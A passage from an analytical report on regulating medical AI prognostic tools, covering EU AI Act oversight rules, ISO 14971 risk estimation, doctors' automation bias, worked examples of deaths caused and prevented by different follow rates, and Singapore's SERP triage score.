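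If the revision takes effect before August 2028, Article 14 may never apply directly to most medical AI. Its replacement is still unsettled. Several governments support a single set of rules for medical AI, according to the Council, but some want to add to the Commission's proposed powers to write them. The Parliament's health committee wants the Commission to propose rules suited to AI devices. It also wants hospitals to have rules on documentation and human supervision for high-risk devices, Calea Europeană reports.

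Some tools might remain high-risk anyway. Bitkom's *Medical devices and in vitro diagnostics* (2026), from Germany's digital industry association, warns that the AI Act's separate list of high-risk uses could still cover medical devices after the move. That list includes systems for triaging emergency patients. A hospital that used RISKINDEX to decide which patients to see first might therefore have to comply with Article 14, while one that used it only to plan follow-up might not.

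### Whether review by a professional lowers the risk

COCIR mainly argues that software rarely harms a patient directly, because somebody has to act on its output first. A professional who reviews that output may stop a mistake before it reaches the patient. The American exemption depends on similar reasoning. A doctor who understands the basis for a recommendation and has time to consider it can rely on her own judgement and use the software more as she would a textbook.

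Some of the earlier findings support this. Intensive care doctors in a simulation stopped 83% of dangerous doses, so review by a doctor can catch recognisable errors and is better than letting software give those doses automatically. The evidence that people check less when they are busy also supports the FDA's decision to keep regulating tools for urgent decisions.

The trials in which a displayed score hardly changed treatment are weaker support, because they don't show that doctors selectively rejected the bad predictions. A manufacturer that cited them to argue for a lower risk class would also be admitting that its score might do little for patients.

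Findings on plausible errors give regulators reason not to rely too heavily on a doctor's review. When the CORA software was wrong, physicians abandoned about a third of their initially correct answers. Whether hospital doctors agreed with a mortality alert was barely related to whether the patient died. COCIR proposes lowering some software by two risk classes, from III to IIa, because a professional oversees it. But doctors' ability to catch errors varies too much between tasks to justify that reduction everywhere.

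The independent-review criterion also depends on giving doctors information about how the software works, but explanations have not reliably helped doctors notice bad advice. More time would not help the woman's doctor much either, because the doctor has no test for checking the 30%.

Article 14 more realistically treats automation bias as a problem developers have to address. But making doctors aware of the bias may not protect them from it. In the experiment with meaningless drug labels, physicians who distrusted AI were influenced about as much as those who liked it. In another trial, physicians trained to use AI were still misled by its errors.

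Putting software in a lower risk class because a doctor oversees its use is therefore easiest to defend when the doctor can recognise and correct a wrong output in time, as with an absurd drug dose. This is hardest to defend when a poor prognosis may lead doctors to withhold treatment, because the patient's death can then make a wrong prognosis look correct.

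## Estimating the risk of a particular tool

A tool's risk class determines how closely outsiders examine it, but is not an estimate of how many patients it is likely to harm. A hospital or manufacturer can use ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, to help estimate that number. The standard defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, according to CEN's *Medical devices* (2026), the final draft of a guide to applying the standard to machine learning.

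A death is equally severe whether or not a doctor made the decision that led to it, so supervision can lower the risk only by making harm less likely. How much less likely depends on the follow rate.

### From a wrong prediction to harm

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (2023) explains how to calculate the probability of harm from a chain of events. In its example, the insulation on a wire inside a device cracks and falls off, and a user then switches the device on and removes the cover. Multiplying the chances of these events gives a 1 in 100,000 chance that the user is exposed to a live wire. A user exposed to it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of touching it and dying, so the overall chance of death is 1 in 100 million.

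For the 78-year-old woman with heart failure, the chain of events might begin with a program that overestimates her risk of death. Her doctor sees the estimate and withholds a treatment she would otherwise have had, and she dies although the treatment would have saved her. The follow rate applies at the step where the doctor withholds the treatment. A manufacturer who claims that supervision removes the risk assumes this rate is zero.

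The electrical example treats the events as independent, since cracked insulation doesn't make a user more likely to open the cover. That assumption doesn't hold for a prognosis, because a wrong prediction can make a doctor more likely to misjudge the patient. The manufacturer therefore needs to know how often doctors follow this tool when it is wrong, not how often they make mistakes in general.

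Harm can also occur without any fault. ISO (2020) gives the example of a defibrillator, which delivers a dangerous shock when it is working properly. Similarly, an accurate prognosis can lead a doctor to withhold a treatment that would have helped, so counting only wrong predictions may underestimate the risk.

Manufacturers also have to consider misuse that results from "readily predictable human behaviour". A doctor short of time who relies on the score alone, against the instructions, seems a clear case. The manufacturer has to include such misuse in the risk estimate even if the manual warns against it.

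CEN's draft guide treats human oversight as one of the measures manufacturers can use to control risk. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to verify that such measures are effective, and the draft suggests user testing to find out whether people can intervene successfully. ISO (2026) published the finished guide in June. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) praises the guide's list of hazards, which includes "overtrust", but says the guide rarely explains how to measure them. Manufacturers therefore have to verify that oversight works, with little guidance on how to measure its effectiveness.

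### Two deaths caused and two prevented

Suppose a hospital uses a prognostic tool for 1,000 patients a year, and a treatment lowers the risk of death by 20 percentage points in those who need it. The tool wrongly gives 50 treatable patients a poor prognosis. Doctors withhold treatment from 30% of these patients, compared with 10% if they had not used the tool.

extra deaths = 50 × (30% − 10%) × 20% = 2

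The tool also correctly flags 100 patients whose need for treatment doctors had overlooked, and 10% more of them get it.

deaths avoided = 100 × 10% × 20% = 2

The total number of deaths stays the same, but different people die. Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer first estimates the risk and tries to reduce it, then weighs the remaining risk against the benefits. The manufacturer should therefore look for a way to prevent the two deaths the tool causes, even though the tool also prevents two others.

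The Indian edition's sample scale has five levels of probability, and the highest, "frequent", starts at 1 in 1,000. Two deaths per 1,000 patients would rank highest for both probability and severity. To lower the probability by one level, doctors would have to follow fewer than 10% of the wrong predictions, and to lower it by two, fewer than 1%. Manufacturers can choose other scales, and the standard doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. But if wrong predictions are this common and can be fatal, supervision has to be extremely good for the risk to look small.

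### Separate rates for right and wrong predictions

In this example, doctors follow 20% of the wrong predictions and 10% of the right ones. They change 20 decisions among 150 patients, an average of about 13%. Anyone who applied that average to both groups would expect 1.3 extra deaths and 2.7 avoided deaths, and would conclude that the tool saves lives.

The result could be much better or much worse with the same average. The tool would prevent four deaths if all 20 changed decisions followed correct predictions, and cause four if they all followed wrong ones. The table shows the net change in deaths per 1,000 patients when the two rates vary separately.

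| Follow rate for wrong predictions | Right: 5% | Right: 10% | Right: 30% | Right: 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | −0.5 | −1.5 | −5.5 | −17.5 |
| 20% | +1 | 0 | −4 | −16 |
| 50% | +4 | +3 | −1 | −13 |
| 90% | +8 | +7 | +3 | −9 |

This tool makes twice as many useful right predictions as harmful wrong ones, so it saves lives overall only if doctors follow right predictions at more than half the rate at which they follow wrong ones. If doctors followed nearly every prediction, the tool would prevent more deaths than it caused, but nine patients would die because of it instead of two.

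The worst results are in the lower left of the table, where doctors follow the wrong predictions and ignore the right ones. This could happen even if doctors act reasonably, because a doctor can withhold a treatment immediately, but to add one she may need a bed, a specialist or a patient willing to take another drug. If the hospital is short of all three, it may get most of the tool's harm and little of its benefit.

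### What raises or lowers the estimate

IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) lists many features that affect the risk of medical software, but the list isn't meant as a checklist. Six facts seem especially important for a prognostic tool.

A tool's risk depends partly on whether its output adds or removes treatment. An unnecessary blood test usually does little harm, but a patient who loses a necessary treatment can die.

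It also matters whether doctors can reverse the decision. If they can, they have time to notice a mistake before it does its full damage. A doctor who wrongly stops a heart drug can restart it the next week, but one who wrongly withdraws a ventilator usually can't undo the mistake. The Indian edition's sample severity scales rate irreversible injury as more severe than treatable injury.

A doctor who can check a prediction is probably less likely to follow it when it is wrong. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) distinguishes software whose logic the user can fully evaluate from software whose logic the user can evaluate only partly or not at all. But even a doctor who can evaluate a prognostic model's logic usually has no test to check its prediction.

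A prediction shown early can influence everything that follows, including which tests the doctor orders, but one shown after she has made a plan may have hardly any effect, as in MARS-ED. Timing also affects how good the evidence is, since a prediction on the first day of a coma may reach the doctor before the sedatives have worn off.

One group of patients can face a much higher risk than the average. Suppose 40 of the 50 wrong predictions fall on 100 patients with a rare heart condition, and the other 10 fall on the remaining 900 patients. At the same follow rate, the tool would cause 1.6 deaths among the 100 and 0.4 among the 900, so a patient with the rare condition would face 36 times the risk of a patient without it. CEN's draft describes a simple test for some such differences, in which the developer changes only the age or sex in a patient's record and compares the two outputs. The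 test could reveal unequal treatment, but the developer would still need real outcomes to know which output was right.

The last fact is how many patients a single fault can reach. A doctor's mistaken belief about kidney disease affects her own patients, but a program with the same mistake repeats it in every hospital that uses the program. *AI in imaging* quotes a warning from American guidance that amplified errors in an AI system could cause "large scale harm". If 40 hospitals each used the tool in the worked example for 1,000 patients a year, it would cause 80 deaths a year, but each hospital would have only two and would probably never notice them. IMDRF adds that where a company installs its software affects how quickly the company can correct or switch off a faulty version.

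### Two tools with the same accuracy

The table applies these facts to an alert for deteriorating ward patients and a model that predicts recovery after cardiac arrest. Both are typical examples, not particular products.

| | Deterioration alert | Model of recovery after cardiac arrest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect on treatment | Usually adds a visit, tests or intensive care | A poor prognosis can lead to withdrawal |
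| Reversible | Usually, because staff can stop the extra care | Continued treatment is, but withdrawal usually isn't |
| Doctor can check it | Partly, by examining the patient | Only by waiting and repeating tests |
| When shown | Often before the patient looks very ill | Possibly within hours, when other evidence is unreliable |
| Who may suffer most from errors | Patients with few recorded measurements | Patients like those whose doctors withdrew treatment early in the past |
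| Reach of one fault | Every ward that uses the alert | Every intensive care unit that uses the model |

Suppose each tool wrongly flags 50 patients in 1,000. Staff respond to 60% of the alert's false alarms, and 1 in 1,000 of the patients who get unnecessary care dies of a complication. The alert then causes 50 × 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.03 deaths. Doctors act on only 10% of the recovery model's wrong predictions, which means they withdraw treatment from five patients. All five would have woken with continued treatment, and all five die. The recovery model therefore causes more than 150 times as many deaths as the alert, although it makes the same number of errors and doctors follow it far less often.

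The hospital is also more likely to learn about the alert's mistakes. A nurse who answers a false alarm finds a patient who is well, while a patient the alert missed will visibly get worse. A wrong prediction from the recovery model can change the patient's treatment in a way that makes the prediction come true.

The alert can still harm patients. Staff who visit a patient who doesn't need them may be late for one who does, and a doctor may check less often on a patient with no alert. If the alert missed 50 deteriorating patients, staff checked less often on 5% of them because there was no alert, and the resulting delay raised their risk of death by 10 percentage points, that would cause another 0.25 deaths. This is far fewer than five but about eight times the harm from the false alarms, so an estimate that excluded missed patients would leave out most of the alert's risk.

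### The Singapore triage score

Nord-Bronzyk, Savulescu and colleagues (2025) take a more favourable view of supervision in *Assessing Risk in Implementing New Artificial Intelligence Triage Tools*. They examined the Score for Emergency Risk Prediction (SERP), which estimates an emergency department patient's risk of death. Researchers at Duke-NUS, a medical school in Singapore, used machine learning to develop it, but the result is a simple points score out of 59, based on the patient's age, heart rate, breathing rate, two blood pressure readings and history of cancer.

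Triage nurses in Singapore sort patients into four categories, from P1 (life-threatening) to P4 (not an emergency). Under the main proposal, nurses would be advised to move a patient up one category if the SERP score is 26 or more, and down one if it is lower. The nurse would make the final decision. In past records, this combined method had an AUC of 0.828 for predicting death within 30 days, compared with 0.722 for the existing categories.

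Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues argue that the risk of a new tool should be compared with the risk of present practice. Emergency nurses work with noise, interruptions and distressed patients, and they may give someone a higher priority just to free up space in a crowded waiting room. The median wait for admission ranges from one hour to more than 28 hours, depending on the hospital and the day. Delaying a useful tool would leave patients exposed to these risks for longer.

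This is a good argument. In the worked example, doctors would withhold treatment from five of the 50 treatable patients even without the tool, and one would die as a result, so the tool is responsible for only two of the three deaths that occur with it. But applying the argument to SERP requires comparing nurses who see the score with nurses who don't. The AUCs don't provide that comparison, because they come from past patients whose nurses had no SERP score.

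The weaker part of the analysis is its estimate of harm. Guidelines from Singapore's health ministry define risk by impact and likelihood. Impact covers how severe the harm would be and how quickly staff could discover and correct the error. Likelihood depends on the model and the level of human oversight. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues infer that the severity of harm would be low because nurses would still apply the usual categories and make the final judgement. But the ministry counts oversight under likelihood, and a nurse's approval would not make too long a wait any less dangerous for a patient with internal bleeding.

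No one knows how much oversight would reduce the likelihood either. The Duke-NUS team proposed a six-month silent trial, in which the program would calculate scores without showing them to nurses. That would be a sensible way to count the wrong scores, but it couldn't show how often nurses would follow them. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues take automation bias seriously, which is one reason they don't want to make the score's recommendations compulsory. They also want data on how nurses use the score once it is introduced.

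They consider it impractical to randomise individual patients in a trial, partly because asking for consent would slow triage. A hospital could avoid some of the delay by randomising the days on which nurses see the score, but it would still have to decide how to handle consent.

The proposal would also move some patients to a lower priority, which could delay their care. A 25-year-old man with a dislocated knee may have a very low risk of death but could lose his leg if the injury has cut off its blood supply. A low SERP score could suggest that he should wait longer. The nurse would probably recognise this emergency but might miss a less obvious one.

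A more cautious version would only move patients up. It had a slightly lower AUC (0.812) and put more patients in P1. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues prefer the two-way version because they fear that overcrowding in P1 would delay care for others. They may be right, but the hospital would have to measure how often nurses would accept a wrong downward move and how much longer patients would wait under the upward-only version.

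Their stronger point is that staff can see the mistake when a patient wrongly put at low risk gets worse, but may not see a wrong prediction of death, which can be self-fulfilling if it leads them to withhold scarce resources. With SERP, that could happen only if a department is so short of resources that staff treat a high score as a reason to give up on a patient, because the proposal would normally move high-scoring patients forward.

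### When nobody knows the follow rate

A manufacturer may have no measured follow rate before launch. CEN's draft recommends judging a risk by severity alone when nobody can estimate the probability of harm. BSI's *Guidance on the application of ISO 14971 to medical device software* gives similar advice for software faults. This is cautious, but it doesn't help much in comparing prognostic tools. The worst possible harm from nearly all of them is death, so the deterioration alert and the recovery model would look equally risky.

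The Indian edition offers a more informative method, in which the manufacturer sets an unknown probability in the chain to 1 and keeps the others. In the worked example, doctors would then withhold treatment from all 50 treatable patients instead of five, causing nine extra deaths. Responding to every false alarm from the alert would cause only 0.05 deaths per 1,000 patients, so its manufacturer has little need to know precisely how often doctors respond to them. A precise rate is much more important for the recovery model, because following every wrong prediction could cause 50 deaths.

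Calculating a range is also useful. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study of a diagnostic system in which clinicians abandoned their own correct decisions for wrong advice in 6% of cases. *Black Box Warning* cites another in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong reading of an ECG in a quarter of cases. Using these figures as follow rates in the worked example would give 0.6 and 2.5 extra deaths. Both studies are of diagnosis, so their figures are only rough guides to prognosis.

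The range should include nearly full compliance, because trained readers sometimes come close to it. In a mammography experiment described in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, readers' accuracy was about 80% when the computer's advice was right. When the advice was wrong, accuracy was 19.8% among inexperienced readers and 45.5% among very experienced ones. The hospital should also calculate the result if doctors follow most of the wrong predictions but few of the right ones, since the tool does the most net harm in that case.

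If the upper end of the range is unacceptable, the manufacturer can reduce the risk before anyone measures the follow rate. ISO 14971 puts safer design first, then protective measures, then warnings and training. For the recovery model, a safer design might withhold the prediction until 72 hours after the cardiac arrest. A protective measure might be a second, independent assessment before doctors withdraw treatment. A warning not to rely on the prediction alone would come last, because warnings are generally the least effective control.

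The hospital can then measure the follow rate in stages. A silent trial shows roughly how often the tool is wrong, although for the recovery model it can't identify every patient who might have woken. Next, doctors can assess simulated patients using a mix of right and deliberately wrong predictions, while a comparison group assesses the same patients without predictions. This gives separate follow rates for right and wrong predictions without putting anyone in danger.

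A small test can make a tool look safer than it is. If doctors followed none of 30 wrong predictions, the true follow rate could still be nearly 10%, which in the worked example would mean about one extra death per 1,000 patients. To rule out a rate above 1%, the hospital would need about 300 wrong predictions with none followed, and more if a few doctors supplied most of the answers. Doctors may also be more careful in a simulation than on a busy ward. Before extending the tool to everyone, the hospital should try it on a few wards, show the prediction for a random selection of patients, and compare how often doctors withhold treatment when the prediction is shown and when it is hidden.
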